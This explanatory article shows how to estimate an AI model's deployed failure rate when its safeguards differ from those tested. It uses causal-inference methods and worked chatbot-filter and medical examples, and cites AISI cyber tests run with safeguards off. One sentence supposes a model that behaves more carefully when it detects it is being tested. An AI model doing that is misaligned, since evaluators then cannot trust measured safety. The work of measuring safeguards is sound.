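# Estimating a deployed AI model's failure rate when its safeguards differ from those in the evaluation

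## What does a failure rate measured under one set of safeguards say about another?

The failure rate of an AI model is the share of inputs, in some stated population, on which the model produces a defined failure, such as working attack code for someone who should not have it. A safeguard is anything a developer or operator adds to the model to prevent failures, such as an output filter, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), or a person who checks the replies. The public product often runs under different safeguards from those in the evaluation, so anyone who wants its failure rate must estimate it from data gathered under other conditions. This is a causal question because it concerns what would happen if the safeguards changed. Most of the methods for answering it come from medicine, where they are used to estimate the effects of treatments rather than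 safeguards.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from testing three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The models tried to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance where safeguards are on, as in public deployment.

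If a failure means breaking into a network on a user's behalf, the Astra models failed in 100% of completed runs on one task. The rate in public use must be far lower, if only because most users never ask for a break-in, but the test doesn't measure it. Safeguards account for only part of the gap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other differences from real conditions that made the attack easier: the network had no security team responding to incidents, a Windows protection for stored credentials was off, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought that a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the results.

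### The quantity wanted

Statisticians define "the rate under other safeguards" using potential outcomes. Let Y equal 1 if the model fails on an input and 0 if it does not. Let A be the safeguard on that input, with A = 1 for an output filter and A = 0 for no filter. The potential outcome Y^a is the value Y would take on that input under safeguard a, whether or not the input actually had that safeguard. Each input has two potential outcomes, Y^1 and Y^0, but a log of past traffic contains only one of them.

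Hernán and Robins (2024), in their textbook *Causal Inference*, introduce the idea with a patient called Zeus, who dies after a heart transplant and would have lived without it. Nobody can see both of Zeus's outcomes, so the effect on Zeus himself is generally out of reach. Averages over a population are a different matter, and under certain assumptions data can reveal them. The average wanted here is

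E[Y^a | target population],

where E means the average and the target population is the set of inputs for which someone wants the failure rate, usually those of the deployment. Because Y is always 0 or 1, this average is a failure rate: the share of deployed inputs that would fail if every one of them had safeguard a.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message may fail on one run and pass on the next. The definition still applies, because Hernán and Robins also allow each individual a probability of the outcome instead of a fixed outcome, and the average is then over those probabilities. A 5% failure rate could mean that one message in twenty always fails, or that every message has a one-in-twenty chance of failing. Comparing E[Y^1] with E[Y^0] also gives only the net effect. In the textbook's imaginary family of 20, transplants kill six people who would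 have lived and save six who would have died, so the death rate is 50% with or without transplants. A filter that rewrites replies could likewise cause some failures while preventing others.

Deployments rarely apply one safeguard to everything. They use a safeguard policy, a rule for which inputs or conversations get which safeguard. For example, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. The failure rate of such a product is an average over inputs that get the stricter treatment and inputs that don't, and it changes whenever the company changes the rule, even if the model and both versions of the safeguard stay the same.

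### What changes between the evaluation and the deployment

An evaluation can differ from a deployment in its mix of inputs, its safeguards and the rule for when each safeguard applies. A hypothetical chatbot illustrates how much each difference can affect the failure rate. Its users send both ordinary and sensitive messages, and its operator can choose which messages to run an output filter on.

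| | Ordinary messages | Sensitive messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the evaluation | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the deployment | 98% | 2% |
| Failure rate without the filter | 0.1% | 5% |
| Failure rate with the filter | 0.05% | 1% |
| Share that the deployment filters | 10% | 90% |

Evaluators who test the model without the filter find a failure rate of 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%, or 2,550 per 100,000 messages. The deployment receives far fewer sensitive messages, about 2,000 in every 100,000, and the other 98,000 are ordinary. Without any filter, it would have 98,000 × 0.001 = 98 failures on ordinary messages and 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 on sensitive ones, or 198 in total. This rate is about a thirteenth of the evaluators' rate, and the difference comes entirely from the mix of inputs, since the model is the same and neither case has a filter.

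Evaluators have good reason to include many difficult inputs in a test, because failures on other inputs are rare and slow to collect. But the resulting failure rates apply only to the kind of inputs tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The other 8.5% is a failure rate among attacks and can't be used as the failure rate for ordinary customers' requests.

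If the operator filters every deployed message, the expected number of failures is 98,000 × 0.0005 = 49 from ordinary messages and 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 from sensitive ones, for a total of 69. This total is E[Y^1] for the deployment. Without the filter, the expected total, E[Y^0], is 198, so the filter prevents an expected 129 failures.

The operator in fact filters selectively, so neither figure matches its records:

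| Deployed messages | Number | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unfiltered | 88,200 | 88.2 |
| Ordinary, filtered | 9,800 | 4.9 |
| Sensitive, unfiltered | 200 | 10 |
| Sensitive, filtered | 1,800 | 18 |
| All | 100,000 | 121.1 |

The log therefore contains about 121 failures per 100,000 messages. That rate is the right estimate for an operator who plans to change nothing, but not for one who is considering removing the filter or extending it to everyone.

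The percentage of failures that a filter removes also depends on the mix of inputs. In the evaluation, the filter cuts the failure rate from 2,550 to 525 per 100,000, a reduction of 79%. Applying that reduction to the deployment's unfiltered rate of 198 per 100,000 predicts a rate of 41 with the filter, but the true figure is 69. The prediction is too low because the filter removes four fifths of the failures on sensitive messages but only half of those on ordinary ones, and sensitive messages have 25 times as much weight in the evaluation as in use.

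### A helpful filter that looks harmful

The log contains both filtered and unfiltered messages, and an analyst might compare the two. This gives a subset estimate, which is the unadjusted failure rate among the cases that happened to have the safeguard of interest.

The 88,400 unfiltered messages have 88.2 + 10 = 98.2 failures, a rate of 111 per 100,000. The 11,600 filtered messages have 4.9 + 18 = 22.9 failures, a rate of 197 per 100,000. On this comparison the filter raises the failure rate by more than three quarters. In truth it lowers the rate by about 65%, from 198 to 69, and it lowers it for both kinds of message. (That the filtered subset's 197 nearly equals the true unfiltered 198 is an accident of the numbers.)

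The two rates are wrong because the operator sensibly sends the dangerous messages to the filter. Sensitive messages therefore make up 15.5% of the filtered group and about 0.2% of the unfiltered one. The comparison is mostly between sensitive and ordinary messages, and the filter's benefit is too small to offset that difference. Logging ten times as many messages would give the same two wrong rates with narrower margins of error.

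Hernán and Robins describe a medical version, in which doctors give scarce hearts to the patients in the worst condition. Of their 20 imaginary patients, 7 of the 13 who receive a transplant die, as do 3 of the 7 who don't, so transplants seem to raise the risk of death. But among patients in critical condition, two thirds die with or without a transplant, and among the rest, a quarter do. Transplants therefore have no effect on the average risk, provided that doctors didn't choose patients based on anything else that affects survival. Even when transplants help, favoring sicker patients can make them look slightly harmful.

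### Why medicine met the problem first

Doctors use risk models to decide whom to treat, so they need to know a patient's risk without treatment. But the models are built from the records of hospitals and surgeries that were already treating people. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of QRISK3, which predicts a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers started with people who were not taking statins, which lower cholesterol, and ignored any statins those people began taking later. The predictions therefore describe the risk in a population where some people take statins. A doctor who reads them as untreated risks will underestimate the danger and may treat too few patients. An operator who used the chatbot's 121 failures to calculate the failure rate without a filter would likewise underestimate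 it.

The error can be large. Van Geloven and colleagues analysed 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, of whom 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old, they estimated a ten-year risk of death of about 43% if transplants stayed as available as they had been, and of 59–62% if there were no transplants at all. Both estimates are correct, but they apply to different conditions. Published models often don't make clear which of these risks they predict. A review they cite found 16 models of death on dialysis, five of which were published without an explanation of how transplants had been handled.

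Selective treatment can also make a risk factor look protective. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) describes a model in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared to do better than those without. The hospital had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but the model's developers had not accounted for that policy. Anyone who used such a model to decide who could safely go without intensive care would select the patients it had been protecting. Researchers still face this problem. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (2026) concerns prognostic models that researchers cannot validate directly in a new population because treatment has since changed.

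Predictions are usually validated by comparing them with what happened. *Prediction Under Interventions* (Keogh and Van Geloven, 2024) points out that this is difficult when some of the people in the data lived under conditions other than those the prediction is about, because their outcomes under the predicted conditions were never observed.

### Three assumptions

If consistency, exchangeability and positivity hold, an analyst can still recover the chatbot's 198 and 69 from its log by modelling the outcomes or reweighting the messages. A well-run randomised experiment meets these three conditions by design, but Hernán and Robins call them "often heroic" when the data are records of ordinary practice. Below, X stands for the measured features of an input, which for the chatbot is only whether the message is ordinary or sensitive.

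**Consistency** means that the observed outcome equals the potential outcome under the safeguard actually applied: if A = a, then Y = Y^a. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* (Voter, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements for this. First, the treatment must have no hidden versions. If "the filter" ran at one threshold in March and another in June, Y^1 has no single meaning. Second, one case's treatment must not affect another case's outcome. This is doubtful for safeguards that carry information between conversations, as some of OpenAI's now do, and in such a deployment the whole account may be a better unit of analysis than the single message. Third, being in the study must not itself change the outcome, so a model that behaved more carefully when it detected a test would break the assumption.

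**Exchangeability** holds when, among cases with the same measured features, the potential outcome is statistically independent of the safeguard the case received (Y^a ⊥ A | X). For the chatbot, this means that the 200 unfiltered sensitive messages would have failed at 1% if the operator had filtered them, just as the 1,800 filtered ones did. The filtered and unfiltered groups plainly differ overall, but exchangeability only requires them to be alike within the ordinary messages and within the sensitive ones.

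An unrecorded feature can bias the estimate if it affects both which safeguard a message gets and whether the model fails. If the operator also filters accounts with a history of abuse, and those accounts write more cunning messages, the filtered sensitive messages will be harder than the unfiltered ones. The analyst can't correct for this without the account history. No test on the log can rule out such a feature, because the test would need the outcomes that the unfiltered messages would have had under the filter. A feature that affects only which safeguard a message gets doesn't cause this bias. For example, if the filter goes down at random in one data centre, and the messages there are no different from the rest, the analyst can ignore the location.

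The same reasoning applies when we use evaluation data to estimate a failure rate in deployment. Inputs with the same measured features must have the same average potential outcomes in the evaluation and in deployment.

**Positivity** is the condition that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of appearing in the data under the safeguard of interest: Pr[A = a | X = x] > 0 for every x that occurs in the target population. An analyst can partly check it by counting, unlike exchangeability. The chatbot's log meets the condition because it has 200 sensitive messages without the filter. If the operator had filtered every sensitive message, the log would contain no evidence of how often the chatbot fails on them without the filter. The log would look the same whether that failure rate was 5%, which would mean 198 failures per 100,000 messages overall, or 50%, which would mean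 1,098.

Passing the count also doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Half of the 198 comes from sensitive messages, and that half is estimated from about ten failures among 200 messages. Chance alone typically changes a count of ten by about three, which changes the estimated total by about 30. The problem gets worse as the analyst records more features to make exchangeability believable, because each new feature divides the log into smaller groups, and eventually some groups contain no unfiltered messages.

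## How can deployment records give the failure rate under a different safeguard policy?

The hypothetical chatbot's log records the kind of each message (X), whether the filter ran (A) and whether the chatbot failed (Y). The operator wants to use these records to recover the expected number of failures, which is 198 with no filter and 69 with the filter on every message.

### From potential outcomes to logged ones

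The assumptions of consistency, exchangeability and positivity let an analyst rewrite the failure rate under safeguard a, E[Y^a], using only logged quantities:

1. E[Y^a] = E[ E[Y^a | X] ]. The overall failure rate is the average of the rates for each kind of message, weighted by how common each kind is. This step is arithmetic and requires no assumption.
2. E[ E[Y^a | X] ] = E[ E[Y^a | X, A = a] ]. By exchangeability, the sensitive messages that had safeguard a would fail under it at the same rate as all sensitive messages, and likewise for ordinary ones. Positivity guarantees that the log contains some messages of each kind with safeguard a. Without them, the inner average would have nothing to average.
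3. E[ E[Y^a | X, A = a] ] = E[ E[Y | X, A = a] ]. By consistency, the potential outcome under a is the observed outcome for every message that had a.

The outer average in the last line is over all messages, including those with a different safeguard. The subset estimate, E[Y | A = a], averages only over the mix of messages that had safeguard a, which is why it was wrong for the chatbot. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) uses the same steps to estimate patients' risks under treatment plans that their doctors didn't follow.

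### Two ways to recover the 198

The last line of the derivation also works as a recipe. The analyst first takes only the cases that had safeguard a and estimates a failure rate for each kind of case. The analyst then uses those rates to predict the risk of every case in the log, and averages the predictions. Voter and colleagues call this an outcome-model estimator:

(1/n) Σ m̂_a(X_i)

Here n is the number of cases, Σ sums over all of them, and m_a(x) is the failure rate for cases of kind x under safeguard a. The hat marks an estimate.

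In the chatbot's log, the failure rate without the filter is 88.2 / 88,200 = 0.1% for ordinary messages and 10 / 200 = 5% for sensitive ones. At these rates, all 98,000 ordinary and 2,000 sensitive messages would produce 98 + 100 = 198 failures without the filter. With the filter, the rates are 0.05% and 1%, so the same messages would produce 49 + 20 = 69 failures.

Inverse-probability weighting uses the logged failures directly and changes how much each one counts. Only 10% of sensitive messages went unfiltered, so each of those stands in for ten sensitive messages and gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Of the ordinary messages, 90% went unfiltered, so each gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The weighted failures are 88.2/0.9 = 98 and 10/0.1 = 100, for a total of 198 again. To estimate failures with the filter on every message, the analyst weights the filtered messages instead: 4.9/0.1 = 49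 and 18/0.9 = 20, which makes 69. The general formula is

(1/n) Σ [ I(A_i = a) / ê_a(X_i) ] Y_i

where I(A_i = a) is 1 if case i had safeguard a and 0 if it didn't, and e_a(x) is the chance that a case of kind x had safeguard a. The weights work because a share e_a(x) of the cases of kind x had the safeguard, and those cases failed at the rate m_a(x). They contribute e_a(x) × m_a(x) to the average, and dividing by e_a(x) leaves m_a(x), which is what the outcome model estimates.

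With two kinds of message, both methods amount to counting and give the same estimate. Real logs have far more features, such as language, topic, length and account age, and most combinations of them are too rare to count. The analyst must therefore fit a statistical model of either how failures depend on the features or how the safeguard assignment depends on them. Boyer and colleagues suggest that weighting may be the better choice when the analyst knows more about how the safeguards were assigned, or when failures are very rare. Both conditions are common with safeguards, since the operator wrote the assignment rule and failures are few.

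The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of method. *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024) used the records of about 450,000 New Zealand patients to predict how much interventions would lower the risk of cardiovascular disease. For people with high blood pressure, the median risk was 4.9%. Lowering their blood pressure would reduce it to 3.2% by one causal estimate and to 4.5% by another.

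### An estimator that survives one wrong model

A doubly robust estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and uses the weighted cases to correct them:

(1/n) Σ { m̂_a(X_i) + [ I(A_i = a) / ê_a(X_i) ] (Y_i − m̂_a(X_i)) }

The correction is zero for cases that had a different safeguard. For the rest, it is the difference between the outcome and the prediction, weighted so that these cases represent the whole population.

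Suppose the analyst's outcome model ignores the kind of message and predicts the overall unfiltered rate, 98.2 / 88,400 or 0.111%, for every message. Without correction, this model gives 111 failures, the same as the subset estimate. But the unfiltered sensitive messages had 10 failures where the model predicted 0.2. Each of these messages counts ten times, so the gap of 9.8 adds 98 failures. The unfiltered ordinary messages had 9.8 fewer failures than predicted, which subtracts 11 after weighting. The corrected estimate is 111 + 98 − 11 = 198.

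Now suppose that the outcome model is right but the weights ignore the kind of message, so every unfiltered message gets the same weight. The predictions already add up to 198, and the gaps between outcomes and predictions average zero for each kind of message, so the wrong weights do no harm. Only when both models ignore the kind of message does the error remain:

| Estimated failures without the filter | Weights use the kind of message | Weights ignore it |
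|---|---|---|
| Outcome model uses the kind of message | 198 | 198 |
| Outcome model ignores it | 198 | 111 |

In practice, both models are usually somewhat wrong. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, showed that the expected error for cases of kind x is then a product:

(m̂_a(x) − m_a(x)) × (1 − e_a(x) / ê_a(x))

The first factor is the outcome model's error, and the second depends on the error in the assignment probability. For example, an analyst might estimate that unfiltered sensitive messages fail 4% of the time when the true rate is 5%, and that a sensitive message has a 12.5% chance of going unfiltered when the true chance is 10%. Using either the outcome model or the weights alone would give 178 failures, which is 20 too few. The doubly robust estimate would be 194, which is 4 too few.

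However, multiplying the errors can make the estimate worse. If the analyst put the chance of going unfiltered at 2%, the second factor would be 1 − 5 = −4, and the outcome model's shortfall of 20 would become an excess of 80. The second model also doesn't protect against an unrecorded cause of both the safeguard and the failures, which biases all three estimators.

The product form also makes it safer to use flexible machine-learning models, whose errors shrink slowly as data accumulate. With 10,000 cases, chance error in an average is on the order of 1/100. If two models each have errors on the order of 1/10, the product of their errors is also about 1/100, whereas either error alone would be ten times as large. The analyst should fit the models on cases that aren't in the final average, so that the models can't memorise the outcomes they are correcting.

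Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. They kept one randomly chosen piece of feedback per example, hid the rest, and then estimated a classifier's error rate, which they knew from the full data. The outcome-model estimates were off by 6 to 28 percentage points on average, because a simple linear model fitted the data poorly. The other two estimators had an average bias below 1 point, and the doubly robust one usually varied less from run to run. The test favored weighting, though, because the researchers had set the selection probabilities and so knew them exactly.

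### Measuring how well someone predicts failures

An operator may want to predict which messages will cause failures and filter only those. A predictor fitted to the chatbot's log would give sensitive messages a risk of 1.4%, because 28 of the 2,000 failed. The predictor would look perfectly accurate when checked against the log, but the risk without the filter is 5%.

To measure the predictor's accuracy without the filter, the analyst replaces Y in the formulas with a loss, which is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. If g(X) is the predicted risk, a common choice is the squared error, (Y − g(X))². The weighted estimator becomes

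(1/n) Σ [ I(A_i = a) / ê_a(X_i) ] (Y_i − g(X_i))²

and the other two change in the same way. For outcomes that are always 0 or 1, the analyst doesn't need a separate model of the loss. Since Y² = Y, the expected squared error for cases of kind x is m_a(x)(1 − 2g(x)) + g(x)², which depends only on the failure rate and the prediction.

Boyer and colleagues show that these estimates are valid even if the predictor is badly built. The predictor can also use fewer features than the analysis adjusts for. For example, an operator could adjust for account history when testing a predictor that uses only the message.

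Boyer and colleagues used a simulation where the right answer was known to compare an ordinary predictor with one designed for untreated patients. On the observed outcomes, the ordinary predictor had a lower mean squared error, 2.9 against 5.5. If nobody had received treatment, its error would have been 3.6 and the other predictor's 1.0, and the weighted estimates matched both figures. In a second simulation, weighting overestimated the mean squared error by 4.7% when the treatment model was wrong, and the outcome-model estimate was 2.9% too high when the outcome model was wrong. The doubly robust estimate was within 0.2% of the true value in both cases.

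The results were less consistent on real data. Boyer and colleagues used a US study with 4,149 eligible people to estimate how well a model would predict heart attacks and strokes if nobody took statins. The outcome-model, weighted and doubly robust estimates of the mean squared error were 0.086, 0.109 and 0.090, all well above the unadjusted 0.069. The three estimates should have roughly agreed, so they concluded that at least one of the underlying models was probably wrong.

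Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, applied the doubly robust version to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They wanted to predict whether a child would be referred again within six months if nobody investigated. They trained one predictor on more than 30,000 calls and another on only those calls that staff hadn't investigated. When they compared the predictions with the recorded outcomes, the first predictor seemed better across all calls, and the two seemed equally good on the uninvestigated calls. The second did better in the doubly robust evaluation, because the first had underestimated the risk in cases where an investigation had helped.

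Nobody could check this result against the missing outcomes, so Coston and colleagues looked at cases in which social workers later removed a child from home. If each predictor had flagged as many calls as staff currently investigate, the first predictor would have missed nearly half of these cases and the second would have missed 27%. They couldn't use removal as the main outcome because the data include it only for investigated calls. An AI operator faces the same restriction if it learns of failures only when a safeguard triggers a review, because its log has no outcomes for messages handled without the safeguard.

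### Policies that filter some messages and not others

Most operators will want to compare selective policies. Machine-learning researchers use the term off-policy evaluation for estimating the results of one policy from data collected under another. Let π(a | x) be the chance that the proposed policy gives safeguard a to a case of kind x. This chance is 0 or 1 if the policy is a fixed rule, and something in between if it involves a random draw. The outcome-model estimator now averages over the safeguards that each case might get:

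(1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a | X_i) m̂_a(X_i)

The weighted estimator multiplies each outcome by the chance of the safeguard that the case had under the proposed policy, divided by its chance under the old one:

(1/n) Σ_i [ π(A_i | X_i) / ê(A_i | X_i) ] Y_i

Suppose that the chatbot's operator wants to filter every sensitive message and a random half of the ordinary ones:

| Logged messages | Failures | Chance under old policy | Chance under new policy | Weight | Weighted failures |
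|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unfiltered | 88.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 49 |
| Ordinary, filtered | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 24.5 |
| Sensitive, unfiltered | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive, filtered | 18 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.11 | 20 |
| All | 121.1 | | | | 93.5 |

The same calculation for a policy that filters all sensitive messages and no ordinary ones gives 98 + 20 = 118 failures. This is three fewer than the current 121, even though the filter would run on 2,000 messages instead of 11,600.

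For a selective policy, positivity only has to hold for the safeguards that the policy would use. If the operator had always filtered sensitive messages, we could still use the log to estimate the 118 failures expected under the selective policy, but not the 198 expected without any filter.

The weights can be calculated only if the old policy chose safeguards partly at random, because a strict rule would give each kind of message only one safeguard. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, therefore recommend adding randomness deliberately, which they tried on Microsoft's Bing search engine. Bing shows an ad above the search results only if its score passes a threshold. For five weeks, the researchers multiplied the thresholds on each of 22 million result pages by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. They then reweighted the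 pages to estimate clicks, revenue and the number of ads above the results at other thresholds.

To check the estimates, they ran Bing with thresholds about 18% lower on a separate group of pages. The measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomness slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

Many safeguards also have thresholds, such as the score at which a filter blocks a reply, so an operator could vary them in the same way. The operator would then know the assignment probabilities exactly, and no hidden cause could affect them. But randomly weakening a safeguard lets some failures through. The 200 sensitive messages that the chatbot's operator left unfiltered led to about eight more failures than they would have with the filter. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are working attack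 code.

### When a safeguard is rarely on, or rarely off

Small assignment probabilities produce large weights, and large weights make an estimate depend on a few cases. When failures are rare and the analyst knows the probabilities, the variance of the weighted number of failures is roughly the sum, over the kinds of message, of

(expected failures under safeguard a) / e_a(x).

For the chatbot without the filter, the estimate of 198 failures has a variance of 98/0.9 + 100/0.1 = 1,109, so its standard error is about 33. If the operator could switch off the filter and count the failures among 100,000 messages, the standard error would be about 14.

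If only 1% of sensitive messages went unfiltered, the standard error would rise to about 100. The log would then contain about 20 unfiltered sensitive messages and, on average, one failure among them, with a weight of 100. The estimate would be near 98 if the log contained no such failure, near 198 with one and near 298 with two. More than a third of logs would contain none. The analyst would then calculate a standard error of only about 10 and might confidently report half the true number of failures.

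A doubly robust estimator can reduce this variance because it applies the large weights only to the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. Dudík and colleagues used one to estimate the average number of visits per user to an internet portal from a biased sample, and its typical error was 13.6% smaller than with weighting alone. The gain is much smaller for rare failures. Even a perfect outcome model would reduce the chatbot's standard error of 33 by only about 2%, because it could predict that 5% of sensitive messages will fail but not which ones.

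Bottou and colleagues suggest leaving out the cases with the largest weights and adding a range for what those cases could have contributed. If the chatbot's analyst left out the unfiltered sensitive messages, the estimate would be 98 from ordinary messages plus 0 to 2,000 from sensitive ones. That range, 98 to 2,098, is correct but too wide to be useful. If the analyst knew from other evidence that the chatbot fails on at most 10% of sensitive messages, the range would narrow to 98–298. More logs from the old policy would hardly narrow the range, because that policy filtered almost all sensitive messages. The analyst would need data on sensitive messages that weren't filtered.

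### Reweighting a language model's replies

All of these weights require the safeguard of interest to have run on some of the logged messages. A new system prompt has not run on any of them, so e_a(x) is zero for every kind of message. The analyst may be able to avoid this problem by treating the whole reply as the policy's choice, because the old prompt may sometimes have produced a reply that the new prompt could also produce. The analyst would then weight each logged reply by its probability under the new prompt divided by its probability under the old one.

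The weight can become very small or very large because a language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the new prompt made each token of a 200-token reply 5% less likely, the weight would be 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. If it made each token 5% more likely, the weight would be about 17,000.

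In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) studied this problem when using people's ratings of one model's replies to evaluate another model. They show that nearly all the weights can be close to zero, in which case the doubly robust correction almost vanishes and the outcome model's error remains. They instead give more weight to rated replies that are close in meaning to the new model's replies. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies, they estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's replies. The usual doubly robust estimator was off by 9 to 13 percentage points, and theirs was off by 3 to 5.

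That is a clear improvement, but an error of 3 points is 15 times the chatbot's failure rate without a filter. The method also assumes that the outcome model makes similar errors on replies with similar meanings. This assumption may not hold for attack code, because changing one line can determine whether the code works.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested 13 estimators on nearly 5,000 prompts and five combinations of models and prompts. It measured how often each estimator correctly identified which of two combinations gave better replies, according to GPT-5's ratings. Weighting alone was right 38% of the time, worse than guessing, and smoothing out the extreme weights raised this to 47%. A doubly robust estimator reached 94.1%, but it also used fresh replies from the models under evaluation. Scoring only those fresh replies did slightly better, at 94.4%.

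Analysts often check weights using the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative. The smoothing raised it from under 1% of the sample to over 80%, but the estimates remained poor because the logs contained too few of the replies that the other models would typically write. The filter example has a milder form of this problem. Its 88,400 unfiltered messages have an effective sample size of about 77,600, but half of the estimate comes from ten failures.

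Landesberg and Narayan think weighting may still work for short outputs, very similar models or choices among a few tools. Choosing between safeguards that have already run also involves only a few options. If an operator gives a new system prompt to a random 5% of conversations, each of those conversations gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, however long the replies are. The probabilities of the individual words cancel out because a model with a given prompt writes the same way whether the operator uses that prompt in 5% of conversations or in all of them.

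## How can a controlled evaluation be carried over to the deployed population?

Deployment logs contain few dangerous messages that went without a safeguard, because operators try to prevent this. In a test, no outsider receives the replies, so evaluators can switch a filter off for half of the sensitive messages without giving anyone working attack code. However, evaluators also choose the test messages, and their mix usually differs from the deployment's. Medical researchers have the same problem when the volunteers in a trial differ from the patients whom doctors will treat. They study it as transportability, the conditions under which a result from one population can be recomputed for another.

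Suppose the chatbot's evaluators send it 200,000 test messages, half ordinary and half sensitive, and toss a coin for each to decide whether to apply the filter. Of the about 100,000 unfiltered messages, 2,550 lead to failures, compared with 525 of the about 100,000 filtered ones. The evaluators also have a sample of messages from the deployment, sorted into ordinary and sensitive, but don't know which ones led to failures. They want to use these two datasets to estimate the deployment's failure rates, which are 198 per 100,000 messages without the filter and 69 with it.

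### What randomisation secures

Let S = 1 for a message in the evaluation and S = 0 for a message in the deployment. Voter and colleagues list five assumptions under which an analyst can carry results from one to the other:

| Assumption | What it means here | Does randomising the filter secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The observed outcome equals the potential outcome under the safeguard applied, in the evaluation and in the deployment | No |
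| Exchangeability of safeguard groups (Y^a ⊥ A given X, S = 1) | Filtered and unfiltered test messages with the same features are alike in their potential outcomes | Yes |
| Positivity of safeguards | Every kind of test message has some chance of getting each safeguard | Yes |
| Exchangeability of populations (Y^a ⊥ S given X) | Test messages and deployed messages with the same features are alike in their potential outcomes | No |
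| Positivity of populations | Every kind of deployed message has some chance of appearing in the evaluation | No |

The coin toss makes the safeguard groups alike even in features that nobody recorded. If the evaluators had run all the unfiltered tests in March and all the filtered ones in June, they could have mistaken the effect of a model update in May for that of the filter. Positivity of safeguards fails when safeguards are off throughout a test, as they were in AISI's tests of the Astra models. Reweighting such results cannot give the failure rate with safeguards on.

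Consistency requires the evaluation and the deployment to use the same safeguard. A filter that sends borderline replies to human reviewers may work well in an evaluation but badly in a deployment where the reviewers have too much to read.

Exchangeability of populations is the hardest assumption to defend. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, call it "a strong and untestable assumption". For the chatbot, it means that sensitive test messages are as hard for the model as sensitive deployed ones. The test messages could be harder if professional attackers wrote them, or easier if they came from a public list that the developer had already trained the model to refuse.

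Evaluators can at least calculate how much an error in the assumed failure rates would affect the estimate. If deployed sensitive messages fail one percentage point more often than the test messages, the deployment has 20 more failures per 100,000 messages than estimated. An error of only a tenth of a point on ordinary messages adds 98 failures. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) gives methods for such calculations.

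### The transport formula

With these five assumptions, the derivation follows the one for deployment logs. It has one extra step, the second, which replaces the deployment's failure rate for each kind of message with the evaluation's:

1. E[Y^a | S = 0] = E[ E[Y^a | X, S = 0] | S = 0 ]. The overall rate is the average of the rates for each kind of message.
2. = E[ E[Y^a | X, S = 1] | S = 0 ]. By exchangeability of populations, each kind of message would fail at the same rate in the evaluation. Positivity of populations guarantees that the evaluation contains that kind.
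3. = E[ E[Y^a | X, S = 1, A = a] | S = 0 ]. Because of the coin toss, the test messages that got safeguard a stand for all test messages of their kind.
4. = E[ E[Y | X, S = 1, A = a] | S = 0 ]. By consistency, these are the outcomes that the evaluators observed.

The inner average comes from the evaluation and the outer one from the deployment. For the chatbot without the filter, the inner averages are 0.1% and 5%, and weighting them by the deployment's mix gives 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%. With the filter, the result is 0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 1% = 0.069%. To estimate the failure rate of a selective policy, the evaluators would also average over the safeguards it applies to each kind of message.

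The last line uses only message features from the deployment, not outcomes or safeguards. This helps when the deployment's outcome records are unreliable, as they often are for AI products, because a user who gets working attack code is unlikely to report it.

Su, Henderson and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Lung Cancer Screening Effects From National Lung Screening Trial*, studied a target population with no outcome data. The trial enrolled about 53,000 current and former smokers in 2002–2004 and randomly assigned them to yearly CT scans or chest X-rays. Su and colleagues wanted to estimate the results for Americans who would have qualified for the trial in 2022. They had data on these people's characteristics from a telephone survey, but no record of who later died. The survey group was older than the trial group, and 37% had a chronic lung condition, compared with 18% in the trial.

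Adjusting for these and other differences raised the estimated number of lung cancer deaths over five years from 118 to 149 per 10,000 people with CT scans, and from 142 to 178 with X-rays. The ratio between the two groups was 0.84 before and after adjustment. The trial's ratio could therefore have been used unadjusted, but its death rates would have been a fifth too low. The estimates still assume that people in ordinary practice would attend their scans, and that doctors would follow up the findings, as in the trial.

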